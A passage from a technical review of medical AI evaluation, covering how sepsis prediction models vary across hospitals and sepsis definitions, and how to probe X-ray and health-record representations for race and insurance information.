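A threshold of 37 would miss 40% of cases at Emory and more than that at Michigan, which has to lower the threshold to 14 to catch the same share of cases. The alert burden is heavier than the last column suggests, because a patient's score can cross the threshold many times. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours.

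Version 1 ran silently on the same encounters. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so the locally tuned version 2 was better and less variable. This does not prove that local tuning caused the improvement, because version 2 also has a new design and Wong and colleagues had no untuned copy of version 2 to test.

They offer several reasons for the remaining variation. Sepsis that patients already have when they arrive is probably easier to predict than sepsis that develops in the hospital. At Emory and MetroHealth, at least 60% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Length of stay may also matter. The typical patient received 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth, and each additional score is another chance for a patient without sepsis to get a high one.

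The model is also less useful at hospitals that draw blood more slowly. It is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Because they were excluded, the AUROC does not reflect this difference.

### One set of scores under three definitions of sepsis

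Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the same scores for the same patients against three definitions of sepsis. They ran version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. They had trained it on earlier patients there using Sepsis-3, a definition common in research. For evaluation they added SEP-1, which US hospitals use for quality reporting, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which is used for public health surveillance.

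| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The 0.09 spread is almost as wide as the spread between the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study. Anyone comparing published AUROCs from two hospitals should therefore check the definitions before looking for differences between the patients.

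Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the threshold that best balanced the two error rates gave a sensitivity of 82% and a false positive rate of 19%, very close to the worked example above. Only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, so just one alert in nine was correct.

Performance also varied with care setting. The AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues attribute the variation to differences in the mix of patients. Emergency department patients range from people with sprained ankles to people in septic shock, while most patients in intensive care are seriously ill and have abnormal test results for many reasons.

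An evaluation's result can depend heavily on which encounters it includes. Over whole encounters, the AUROC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure is higher because 68% of encounters ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and the model could easily rank most of those patients below patients with sepsis. The 2021 Michigan study included only hospital stays, whereas Wong and colleagues also included emergency visits, so comparing the old AUROC of 0.63 with the new 0.82 would exaggerate the improvement.

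The relation between data and outcome may also change within a single hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compares nine services of one hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables were statistically significantly associated with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Lactate was the only variable significantly associated with sepsis in all nine services. Significance depends on the number of patients as well as the strength of the association, so these percentages may overstate the contrast.

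### Why place and social position are hard to separate

In Wong and colleagues' data, 92% of encounters with Black patients took place at Emory or MetroHealth, the two systems where the model's AUROC was higher, compared with 54% of encounters with white patients. Pooling all four health systems would therefore tend to make the model look better for Black patients, even if it ranked both groups equally well within each system. Wong and colleagues avoided this by analysing each system separately, and found that performance in each group followed the group's sepsis rate, with no major deviation by age, sex, race or ethnicity. They did not audit performance by insurance.

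Insurance affects where people get care, because hospitals and clinics do not all accept the same plans, and it can also affect when they seek it. People who have no regular doctor or fear the bill may wait until an infection is severe and then go to an emergency department. A model may easily rank these patients correctly because the signs are already obvious, yet give doctors little warning. At Emory, the model had a high AUROC, but its typical correct alert came only 1.9 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. At Michigan, where its AUROC was lowest, the typical correct alert came 7.3 hours before. Evaluators comparing insurance groups should report this lead time alongside the error rates.

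Comparing patient groups within one site rules out differences between hospitals as the reason for a gap, although one group may still have arrived at a later stage of illness. Comparing the same group across sites shows how the model's performance for that group depends on the site. If sensitivity for Medicaid patients is 80% in one hospital and 65% in another, the average would hide a problem that the second hospital may be able to fix.

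With both comparisons, an evaluator can also check whether the gap between groups is the same at every hospital. A similar gap everywhere suggests a cause that affects those patients wherever they are treated, such as arriving late for care or having thin records, while a gap at only one hospital suggests local practice. In Lotfinia and colleagues' chest X-ray study, for example, the median racial gap in false positive rates was twice as large in Boston as at Stanford, though the Boston result was also more subject to chance.

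The same caution applies to the results at Mass General Brigham, where the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients. Sepsis was also less common among Black patients, at 2.1% of encounters compared with 3.3%, perhaps because more of their visits were minor and ended with the patient going home. Comparing only admitted patients from the two groups would help show whether the model really ranks risk more accurately among Black patients.

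### Splitting a performance drop into two parts

When a model performs worse at a second hospital, an evaluator can estimate how much of the drop comes from differences in patient mix and how much from a change in how the data relate to the outcome. Demographers use the same arithmetic to compare death rates in countries with different age structures.

Suppose that a sepsis model's sensitivity is 80% in hospital A and 62% in hospital B. The evaluator divides the sepsis cases by where they began:

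| | Share of cases, A | Sensitivity, A | Share of cases, B | Sensitivity, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began before arrival | 80% | 85% | 40% | 80% |
| Began in hospital | 20% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| All cases | 100% | 80% | 100% | 62% |

If A had B's mix of cases but kept its own sensitivities, its overall sensitivity would be $0.4 \times 85\% + 0.6 \times 60\% = 70\%$. Patient mix therefore accounts for 10 of the 18 points (from 80% to 70%). The other 8 points (from 70% to 62%) remain when the mix is the same, so the model detects comparable cases less often in B. In symbols, if $\pi(s)$ is the share of cases of type $s$ and $m(s)$ is the sensitivity for them,

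$$m_A - m_B = \sum_s \bigl[\pi_A(s)-\pi_B(s)\bigr]\,m_A(s) + \sum_s \pi_B(s)\,\bigl[m_A(s)-m_B(s)\bigr]$$

The difference can also be split another way. Applying B's sensitivities to A's patient mix gives 74%, which attributes 12 points to patient mix and 6 to the changed relation. Reporting both versions is best.

With dozens of variables, a table would need too many types of case, so evaluators weight individual patients instead. They train a classifier to tell the two hospitals' patients apart, using equal numbers from each. If the classifier gives a patient from A a 75% chance of coming from B, that patient gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The weighted patients from A then resemble those in B, and the model's performance on them corresponds to the 70% above.

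Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, use weights of this kind to predict how a model trained at one hospital will do in a wider population whose medical records nobody has. If $U$ stands for the characteristics that determine who attends the hospital, such as income, education and disability, each patient's weight is

$$w(U) = \frac{p(U)}{p(U \mid \text{attends the hospital})}$$

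Suppose people with low incomes are 30% of the population but 10% of the hospital's patients. To match the population, each low-income patient gets a weight of 3 (30/10) and every other patient a weight of 0.78 (70/90). If the model's average error is 0.20 for people with low incomes and 0.10 for others, its average error will be 0.11 among the hospital's patients but 0.13 in the population. When the population data lack a characteristic needed for the weights, such as disability, Liu and colleagues calculate an upper limit for the error by assuming the least favourable value for each patient.

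Weighting has limits that matter especially for social determinants of health. If B treats a kind of patient whom A never sees, no weighting can make up for the absence. If neither hospital records income, any effect of income that the recorded variables don't capture is counted as a "changed relation", although it is really a difference between the patients. If A's doctors order more tests, identical patients will look different in the data, and the split may attribute part of the drop to patient mix. A different definition of the outcome usually shows up as a changed relation. The split can therefore help an evaluator decide where to look next, but it doesn't identify the cause.

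### Moving a health record foundation model

Developers have hoped that health record foundation models would transfer between hospitals more easily than conventional models. Jeanselme and colleagues tested this by applying a frozen encoder from Stanford to Columbia's patients. They then fitted a logistic regression to the representations using Columbia's outcomes, as in the rest of their benchmark. Across the prediction tasks, the Stanford encoder did consistently worse than the same type of encoder trained at Columbia, and also worse than conventional models built there.

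Since the last step used Columbia's outcomes, neither prevalence nor the definition of the outcome is likely to explain the shortfall. The representation must have kept less of the information that was useful for Columbia's patients. One possible reason is that Columbia's patients averaged 118.4 distinct recorded events a year, compared with 28.6 at Stanford. Jeanselme and colleagues think both the patients and the recording practices differ between the two sites. An encoder trained on sparse records may represent an ordinary Columbia patient as unusually ill.

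The test covered one encoder and one move between hospitals, and it compared performance over all patients together, so it doesn't show whether performance drops more for patients who rarely see a doctor. The drop could even be smaller for them, because their records at Columbia might resemble typical Stanford records more closely than other patients' records do.

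## Testing what social information a representation contains

Error rates and AUROCs describe how a model behaves but don't show what its representation contains. An evaluator can test for social information by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict an attribute such as insurance type from the representation alone.

### Race in scans and nursing notes

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. The networks achieved an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, from which radiologists generally cannot tell a patient's race. The AUROC was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

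Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an explanation but could not identify the features responsible. A classifier that received only age, sex, diseases and body build reached an AUROC of 0.65, far below the networks' scores. The networks did about as well on X-rays with no recorded disease, and the result held when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. Blacking out any one ninth of the image made almost no difference.

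These networks were trained to predict race, so their results show that the images contain information about race, but not whether a model trained to detect disease keeps it. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, tested this by freezing a network trained to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR and replacing its final layer with one trained to predict race. The AUROC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for white patients and 0.80 for Asian patients, compared with 0.97 or 0.98 for a network trained on race from the start. The disease model had therefore kept much of the information about race. *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings* (2024) reports a similar result for frozen embeddings of CT scans, with an AUROC of 0.878 for race.

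Clinical notes also contain information about race. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) used nursing notes on about 28,000 patients in Boston and 30,000 at Columbia. They deleted words that state a patient's race and, at Columbia, also neighbourhoods, hospitals and area codes that could reveal it. Their best classifiers still distinguished Black from white patients with an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 at Columbia. Forty-two doctors who each read ten of the Boston notes identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time.

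Some of the predictive words were names of diseases more common in one group, such as sickle cell disease, but others were more worrying. Words for reddened or bruised skin predicted that a patient was white, which may mean that nurses overlook these signs on darker skin. "Difficult" predicted that a patient was Black, because nurses more often described Black patients' veins as difficult to find and more often called the patients themselves difficult. After Adam and colleagues removed the 25 most predictive words for each race, the AUROC in Boston was still 0.73.

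They also simulated how this information could do harm. They used real notes on equal numbers of Black and white patients, randomly assigned an invented condition to half of the patients, and invented a treatment that white patients with the condition received more often. A model trained on the redacted notes learned part of the bias. When the treatment gap in the training data was 30 percentage points, the gap in the model's recommendations was nearly 10 points.

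### How to probe a representation

The procedure has six steps.

1. **Freeze the encoder.** If the encoder kept training, its representation would change to suit the attribute, and the result would no longer describe the model that the hospital uses.
2. **Extract one vector per patient.** If a patient has four X-rays, the evaluator can average the four vectors or pick one at random.
3. **Split the data by patient.** All of a patient's data must be in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the probe can recognise a patient it has already seen and recall the answer.
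4. **Train a simple classifier** to predict the attribute, and measure its AUROC on the test patients, with a confidence interval.
5. **Train a baseline** on the same patients using only their age, sex and diagnoses.
6. **Shuffle the attribute labels** among patients and repeat the third and fourth steps. The AUROC should now be close to 0.5.

The usual classifier is a logistic regression. It turns the representation $z$ into a probability with the same formula as the disease prediction, but the evaluator fits new weights to predict the attribute. These weights may be quite different from the disease model's weights $w$.

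The shuffled labels check the evaluation procedure. If an evaluator has wrongly put some of a patient's X-rays in the training set and others in the test set, a probe that recognises patients will predict even shuffled labels better than chance, which reveals the mistake. This works only if all of a patient's images get the same shuffled label.

The baseline shows how much of the result could come from ordinary differences between the groups. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, used heart ultrasound videos to show how such differences can inflate a result. They trained networks to distinguish white from other patients while varying the proportion of men in each group. With equal proportions, the AUROC was 0.57. It rose towards 0.84 as the training data approached a split in which all the white patients were men and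 all the others were women. The network was predicting sex, which was correlated with race in those data, and 0.84 is about the AUROC a network achieves when it predicts sex.

In the same study, a classifier that received only patients' diagnoses predicted race with an AUROC of 0.62. The networks trained on single views of the heart at the same hospital had AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.63. Without the diagnosis-only baseline, the network results might have looked like evidence of racial differences in the heart itself.

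#### Choosing the classifier

The result also depends on the probe. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, probed six encoders that had learned by matching X-rays to written reports. They compared a linear probe with a small neural network that has one hidden layer. These are the AUROCs for three of the encoders:

| Encoder | Sex, linear probe | Sex, small network | Race, linear probe | Race, small network |
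|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| BioViL | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

A failed probe doesn't prove that a representation lacks the information. The information may be in a form that the probe cannot use, or there may be too few patients to train the probe on. An evaluator who used only the linear probe on BioViL would have wrongly concluded that its representation contains no information about race.

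If the disease model's last step predicts from a weighted sum of the entries in $z$, a linear probe is a fairer test of what that step could use than a small network, which can combine the entries in ways that step never does. Reporting both results makes sense, especially if developers might later build other models on the same encoder.

### What an AUROC of 0.70 means

An AUROC of 0.70 for private insurance means that the probe scores a randomly chosen privately insured patient higher than a randomly chosen publicly insured one 70% of the time. The average representation therefore differs between the two groups.

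An AUC of 0.70 doesn't mean that the probe is right about 70% of patients. Suppose that 36% of patients have private insurance, the rest have public insurance, and the probe's scores in both groups follow normal distributions of equal width. Guessing "public" for everyone would be right 64% of the time. The best use of the probe's scores would raise this to about 68%, so the probe is almost useless for working out a particular patient's insurance.

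A signal this weak could still matter for a group. In the earlier example with invented groups A and B, B's scores were 0.4 standard deviations higher, which raised its false positive rate from 26% to 40%. Using these scores to predict whether a healthy patient belonged to A or B would give an AUROC of only 0.61. An AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, enough to produce a serious gap in error rates if the disease prediction depends on the same information.

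Evaluators can determine whether a model uses the social information in its representation only by changing the representation and observing the prediction. Sourget and colleagues caution that a successful probe doesn't establish use. In their study, the probe, a small network, predicted sex from all six encoders with an AUROC of at least 0.86, yet the encoders' ability to detect disease differed less between men and women than between age groups.

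### Predicting insurance from normal chest X-rays

*Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types* (Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) tested whether chest X-rays contain information about insurance even when the patients have no visible chest disease.

The study used 36,255 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and 6,261 from CheXpert. To reduce confounding, it kept only images labeled "no finding" that showed no tubes or other support devices. It also excluded everyone aged 65 or over, to leave out patients who have Medicare because of their age. It combined Medicaid and Medicare into one "public" group to compare with private insurance.

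They trained three kinds of neural network to predict the insurance type, and made sure that no patient was in both the training and the test data. These were the AUROCs:

| Network | Boston (MIMIC-CXR) | Stanford (CheXpert) | Boston, white patients only | Stanford, white patients only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| SwinV2 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| MedMamba | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

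With random labels, the AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.51. Chen and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but we can estimate them from the size of the test sets. If every test image came from a different patient, the margin of error for the best network would be about 0.02 in Boston and 0.04 at Stanford. The true margins are wider wherever patients contributed several images. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the main result.

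As a baseline, they trained five other classifiers on age, race and sex. The best reached 0.59, well below the best image network.

The comparison restricted to white patients tests whether the networks predict insurance type mainly from race. Networks can detect race, and in the Boston training set, 44% of images from white patients came from people with private insurance, compared with 27% of images from Black patients. But the AUROC in Boston barely changed when all the patients were white, so race cannot be the main source of the signal there. At Stanford, the AUROC dropped by up to 0.04, possibly because only about 2,500 training images remained.

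The team divided each Boston X-ray into nine patches to find out where in the image the information is. They trained a MedMamba network with each patch blacked out in turn. The AUROC stayed between 0.65 and 0.67, compared with 0.67 for the whole image. With only one patch visible, it was between 0.59 and 0.64. No single part of the image is necessary, and most parts contain some of the information.

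Chen and colleagues also conclude that the upper two thirds of the image contain more of it, but the evidence for this is weaker. Although the best single patch was the top-left corner and the worst was the bottom-right, the difference was only 0.05 and came from one network on one test set. Corners can also contain the markers that staff add to X-rays, so the useful information in a corner doesn't necessarily come from the patient's body.

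The study trained whole networks to predict insurance, as Gichoya and colleagues did for race. It therefore shows that the X-rays contain information about insurance, but not that a disease model's representation keeps that information.

### Age, disability and equipment as explanations

Chen and colleagues suggest that the networks may detect faint physical effects of social conditions, such as long-term stress or poor nutrition. They acknowledge that differences in how staff take the X-rays are also a plausible explanation. Their tests do not rule out several simpler explanations.

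Age may explain part of the network's ability to predict insurance from X-rays. The team sorted patients into three age bands, the oldest being 50 to 64. If the baseline classifiers used these bands, they had less information about age than the images contain, because a network can estimate age from an X-ray much more precisely. An earlier attempt to predict insurance, in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), also reached an AUROC of 0.70. That network responded mainly to joints and the edges of bones, which suggested that it was using age. Excluding patients over 65 removes most of this problem, but insurance still varies with age among younger patients. At Stanford, 57% of training images from patients under 40 came from people with private insurance, compared with 44% of those from patients aged 50 to 64.

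Disability is a more serious problem, because people under 65 usually qualify for Medicare through a long-term disability. About half of them describe their physical health as fair or poor, compared with 19% of beneficiaries aged 65 or over, according to *Overall satisfaction with Medicare is high* by KFF, a US health policy research organisation. KFF's *Medicare's Role for People Under Age 65 with Disabilities* reports that 34% of people receiving federal disability insurance in 2014 qualified because of mental disorders and 28% because of diseases of the muscles, bones and connective tissue. People with kidney failure qualify for Medicare without the usual waiting period.

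Medicaid enrollment can also reflect disability. In 2021, 4.8 million people had Medicaid but not Medicare because they received disability benefits, and another 4.6 million had both, according to KFF's *The Connection Between Social Security Disability Benefits and Health Coverage*. The "public" group in the X-ray study therefore mixes people on low incomes with people who have serious illnesses, many of whom are also poor.

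The "no finding" label covers only the listed chest abnormalities, so it doesn't exclude these illnesses. An X-ray of a patient with severe arthritis can be labeled "no finding" even though the shoulders and spine look different. Including diagnoses, which are available for the Boston patients in MIMIC-IV, would have made the baseline more informative.

The signal could also come from the equipment, because the study included X-rays from both fixed and portable machines. As Chen and colleagues point out, the signal was strongest in Boston, where all the images come from one hospital, so differences between hospitals cannot be the whole explanation. But one hospital still has several departments and many machines. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that how staff take an X-ray affects a network's ability to recognise race, and the same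 could be true of insurance.

A better test would compare Medicaid with private patients of the same age with similar diagnoses, using X-rays taken from the same direction on the same kind of machine. Lotfinia and colleagues ran a similar check on error rates. Racial gaps in false positive rates were significant in 114 of their 117 models when they held the hospital fixed, and in 102 when they also held the X-ray view fixed, so the view accounted for little of that result. Nobody has yet reported such a check for insurance prediction.

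If the AUROC for predicting insurance fell to 0.5 in such a test, the signal would come from illness or equipment rather than from subtler effects of poverty, though a disease model could still use that signal.

### Information spread across an X-ray embedding

Santos, Marzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*, studied embeddings from two foundation models, CXR Foundation and BiomedCLIP, which represent an X-ray with 1,376 and 512 numbers respectively. Small neural networks trained on these embeddings could predict age, sex, ethnicity and insurance type in images from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The team tested each network on patients who were not in its training data.

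They then tried to remove the information. For each attribute, they measured how strongly the probe's output responded to each entry of the embedding, deleted the 10%, 20% or 50% of entries with the strongest effect, and trained a new probe on the rest. Even after they deleted half the entries, the AUROC for sex fell by less than 0.01. Predictions of age, ethnicity and insurance hardly changed either.

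Deleting the most informative half of the entries changed almost nothing, so the remaining entries must largely repeat what the deleted ones contained. Suppose instead that several hundred entries each carried a small, independent hint about insurance, all equally strong, and that together they gave an AUROC of 0.70. The distance between the groups, in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the number of entries, so deleting half of them would shrink it from 0.74 to 0.52 and lower the AUROC to 0.64. If some hints were stronger than others, deleting the strongest half should lower it further. Similarly, a record of people's arm length, leg length and shoe size would still indicate their height after someone deleted the arm lengths.

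Sourget and colleagues found a compatible pattern with a different method. They averaged the embeddings in each patient group and compared the averages entry by entry. The differences between men and women, and between white and Black patients, were small and spread over many entries.

*Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings* concludes that deleting individual entries is a poor way to remove a patient's attributes from an embedding. The experiment doesn't rule out other methods. For example, an attribute can lie along a direction that combines hundreds of entries, and one could remove that direction instead of deleting entries.

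The insurance result may partly reflect age, which these embeddings also contain, unless all the patients were under 65.

Embeddings that contain this information can still be as good a starting point for a diagnostic model as the images themselves. *Embedding vs Image-Based AI* (Bahre, Hamidi and colleagues, 2025) compared chest X-ray models built on embeddings with models trained directly on images. The models built on embeddings diagnosed disease at least as well and were fairer.

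### Structure found without attribute labels

An evaluator can probe only for recorded attributes, and income and housing are usually missing. The evaluator can instead find the main ways the representations differ from one another, then investigate what those differences correspond to.

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the representations vary most. If $u$ is a direction of length 1, the first component is

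$$u_1 = \underset{\|u\|=1}{\arg\max}\; \mathrm{Var}(u \cdot z)$$

The second component is the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each patient has a score $u_1 \cdot z$ on the first component, and the evaluator can compare these scores with age, number of visits or any other characteristic. Calculating the components requires no attribute labels.

Clustering sorts patients into groups with similar representations. A common method, k-means, starts with $k$ provisional centres and assigns each patient to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its patients, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The evaluator can then check whether the groups differ socially. Suppose 20% of all patients have Medicaid, but 35% of a cluster of 400 patients do. In a random group of 400, the figure would usually be between 16%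 and 24%, so the cluster is probably related to insurance or to something correlated with it. But k-means returns $k$ groups even if the representations vary continuously, without separate groups, so the evaluator should also check whether similar clusters appear with another random start or a different $k$.

Ledebur, Devetak and Klimek (2026) analysed such a representation in *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden*. They trained an encoder on hospital records from 1997 to 2009 for 7.4 million patients in Austria. The encoder took each patient's sex, the diagnoses from each hospital stay and the time between stays, and produced a vector of 32 numbers.

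The researchers trained the encoder without using outcomes. They made two incomplete copies of each patient's history by randomly leaving out some stays and diagnoses. The encoder learned to give the two copies similar vectors and different patients different ones, which required it to represent whatever makes a patient's history recognisable.

The first principal component explained 12.1% of the variation between patients. The researchers sorted patients into tenths by their score on it:

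| Characteristic | Average in lowest tenth | Average in highest tenth | Rank correlation with the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 32.8 years | 89.5 years | 0.75 |
| Recorded diagnoses | 2.8 | 20.4 | 0.65 |
| Elixhauser score (a measure of existing illness) | 0.03 | 10.1 | 0.58 |
| Hospital visits | 1.8 | 9.2 | 0.52 |

The encoder never received the patients' ages, yet age had the strongest correlation with the first component, probably because diagnoses reveal age. Few 30-year-olds have dementia or a broken hip, for example. Sex was one of the inputs but had a correlation of only 0.07. The first component can therefore miss information that the representation almost certainly contains.

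This component also mixes age, illness and visits, so it would be wrong to label it "use of care" or "age". Later components mix them in other ways. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures into individual features.

#### When the number of visits reflects access to care

How often people visit hospitals depends on both their health and their access to care, so a representation that tracks the number of visits may reflect either or both. In the Austrian data, the rank correlation between visits and the Elixhauser score was 0.45, so measured illness accounts for only part of the variation in visits. The rest could come from access, illnesses that the score misses, or differences in how doctors practise.

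More visits don't always mean better access, either. Two 55-year-olds might have equally severe diabetes, but one sees a specialist every three months and is never hospitalized, while the other can't get an appointment and is hospitalized three times. The first patient would have more visits in a record of outpatient appointments, but the second would have more in a record of hospital stays, such as the Austrian one.

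An evaluator would need to compare equally ill people before treating the number of visits as a sign of access. Recorded diagnoses are a poor way to match them, because people who see doctors more often tend to have more diagnoses recorded. Laboratory results from a programme that tests everyone, or patients' own reports of their health, would be better. If visits still differed by insurance or distance from the nearest clinic, access would be a plausible reason. The evaluator could also follow the same patients through a change in coverage, such as when uninsured Americans join Medicare at 65.

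Ledebur and colleagues could not make such comparisons because their data contain no socioeconomic information, outpatient diagnoses or laboratory results. Austria also insures almost everyone, so the cost of care may affect hospital visits less than in the United States. The main component in their study is therefore better evidence about age and illness than about social determinants of health.

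The number of visits can also distort the outcome. Ledebur and colleagues used the embedding to predict whether patients would die in hospital or receive diagnoses in two new disease categories within five years. They compared patients of similar age and sex who had the same risk according to a conventional model. The fifth whose risk the embedding raised the most averaged 5.1 earlier visits, compared with 3.2 for the fifth whose risk it lowered the most. The outcome occurred in 61% of the first group and 49% of the second. Some of this difference may arise because people who see doctors more often have more chances to receive a new diagnosis. The researchers adjusted for the time since the last admission, and the embedding kept its small advantage over the conventional model (AUROC 0.729 versus 0.724). They did not report adjusting for the number of visits.

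### Misleading two-dimensional plots

Papers often show embeddings as a scatter plot with one dot per patient, coloured by race or insurance type. Even if the colours are thoroughly mixed, the embedding may still contain information about the attribute.

Sourget and colleagues plotted X-ray embeddings on their first two principal components and saw no clear pattern by sex, race or age. However, their probes could predict all three from the same embeddings.

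A plot like this omits most of the variation in the representation. In the Austrian study, the first component explained 12.1% of it and the second cannot have explained more, so a plot of the two leaves out at least three quarters. Information about insurance could be almost entirely in the omitted part. Even if the plot showed the direction that best separates two equal-sized groups, an AUROC of 0.70 would mean that group membership accounts for only about an eighth of the variation along it, and the dots would still overlap heavily.

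Plots can also suggest structure that isn't meaningful. The plotting methods t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep similar patients close together. They distort larger distances to do this, so the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them are unreliable. Changing a setting can split one cluster into several. Drawing order matters too, because if 70% of the patients are white and the software draws their dots last, those dots can completely cover a group of Black patients.

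A clear cluster may be real but have a mundane cause. For example, if an embedding separates portable from fixed X-rays, the plot will show two clusters, and one may contain more Medicaid patients because more of them had portable X-rays. The evaluator can check this by training the insurance probe separately within each cluster. If the probe does no better than chance in either cluster, and both have enough patients to detect a real signal, then the type of X-ray explains the apparent separation by insurance.

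## Testing whether the model uses that information

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the attribute, so evaluators need other tests. They can compare how a representation encodes the disease and the attribute, or change the attribute and check whether the predictions change.

### Information that is present but unused

Suppose an encoder reduces each chest X-ray to two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$. Patients with pneumonia score higher on $z_1$. Medicaid patients average 0.74 standard deviations higher on $z_2$ than privately insured patients, so a probe can predict insurance with an AUROC of 0.70. The two insurance groups don't differ on $z_1$.

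Let $d = (0,\ 0.74)$ be the average difference between the groups and $w$ the weights of the disease classifier. A shift of $d$ changes the log-odds of pneumonia by

$$w \cdot d = |w|\,|d| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. If $w$ has length 2, tilting it has these effects:

| Angle | Weights $w$ | Change in log-odds | A predicted risk of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
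| 90° | (2, 0) | 0 | 20% |
| 80° | (1.97, 0.35) | 0.26 | 24% |
| 60° | (1.73, 1) | 0.74 | 34% |

The probe's AUROC is 0.70 in every row. When the directions are perpendicular, the insurance information has no effect on the prediction. When they are 60° apart, it can move a patient's prediction over a 30% decision threshold.

This calculation covers only the last step of the model. In a real network, an earlier layer could already have used information about insurance to compute $z_1$. The evaluator should take $d$ from the difference between the groups' average $z$ rather than from the probe's weights, which can point in another direction when the entries of $z$ are correlated.

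A gap in error rates doesn't show that a model uses demographic information either, since Lotfinia and colleagues found racial gaps even with an untrained encoder. They found the same pattern with encoders trained on X-ray reports from which they had deleted demographic terms, or to which they had added a sentence stating the patient's race, sex and age band. The final classifier could still respond to race, though, because even random weights preserve some of the information in an image.

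### Comparing the directions for disease and attribute

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, showed that a successful probe is weak evidence that a model uses the information. They trained networks to detect 14 conditions in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, froze them, and probed them for race. In CheXpert, the probe's AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.80, depending on the racial group. It was almost as high, 0.77 to 0.79, for a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 for a network with random weights.

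They then compared the directions in which the representation encodes disease, race and sex. In the disease model, the first principal component separated X-rays labelled "no finding" from those showing pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Race and sex showed no visible pattern, but younger patients clustered with "no finding". The team also trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. Its first component mainly encoded sex, its second disease, and its third and fourth race. Across the components that mainly encoded disease in the two networks, only one of the comparisons between racial groups or between the sexes was statistically significant.

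Glocker and colleagues concluded that they had no strong evidence that the disease model uses race. They also warned that their plots could miss weak associations, and some of their results suggest that it may use race. The scores for pleural effusion were shifted for Black patients, and the model's error rates for them still differed after the team matched the test groups on age and disease prevalence.

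Principal components are perpendicular by construction, so the right angles between them are not evidence in themselves. Two random directions in a representation with 768 entries are also usually close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, so about 19 in 20 such pairs are within 4 degrees of perpendicular. The 80° angle in the table above would be a large departure from that range.

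According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), this line of research suggests that disease models learn racial shortcuts only to a minor degree, if at all. The paper adds that differences between racial groups were more pronounced in a foundation model's embeddings.

Other researchers compare maps of the pixels that matter for each prediction. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work in which the same team concluded from such maps that Alzheimer's classifiers exploit sex and race in brain scans. Overlapping maps are fairly weak evidence, because a disease and an attribute can affect the same part of the body in different ways.

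### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) introduced a test for this. They train many versions of a model, varying how much information about an attribute the encoder keeps, and check whether the versions that keep more are less fair.

To test for age, they add a second output that predicts age from the same representation. The encoder then learns from a combination of two gradients:

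$$\nabla L_{\text{disease}} + \lambda\, \nabla L_{\text{age}}$$

Here $L$ is the error on each task. A positive $\lambda$ makes the encoder keep more information about age, and a negative one pushes it to discard that information. Brown and colleagues trained 125 models, using 25 values of $\lambda$ with five random starts each. For each model, they measured the error of a linear age probe in years, and how steeply sensitivity and the false positive rate changed with age. They called this steepness "separation", which is the measure of unfairness here.

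| Task and training data | Difference in average age between patients with and without the condition | Rank correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
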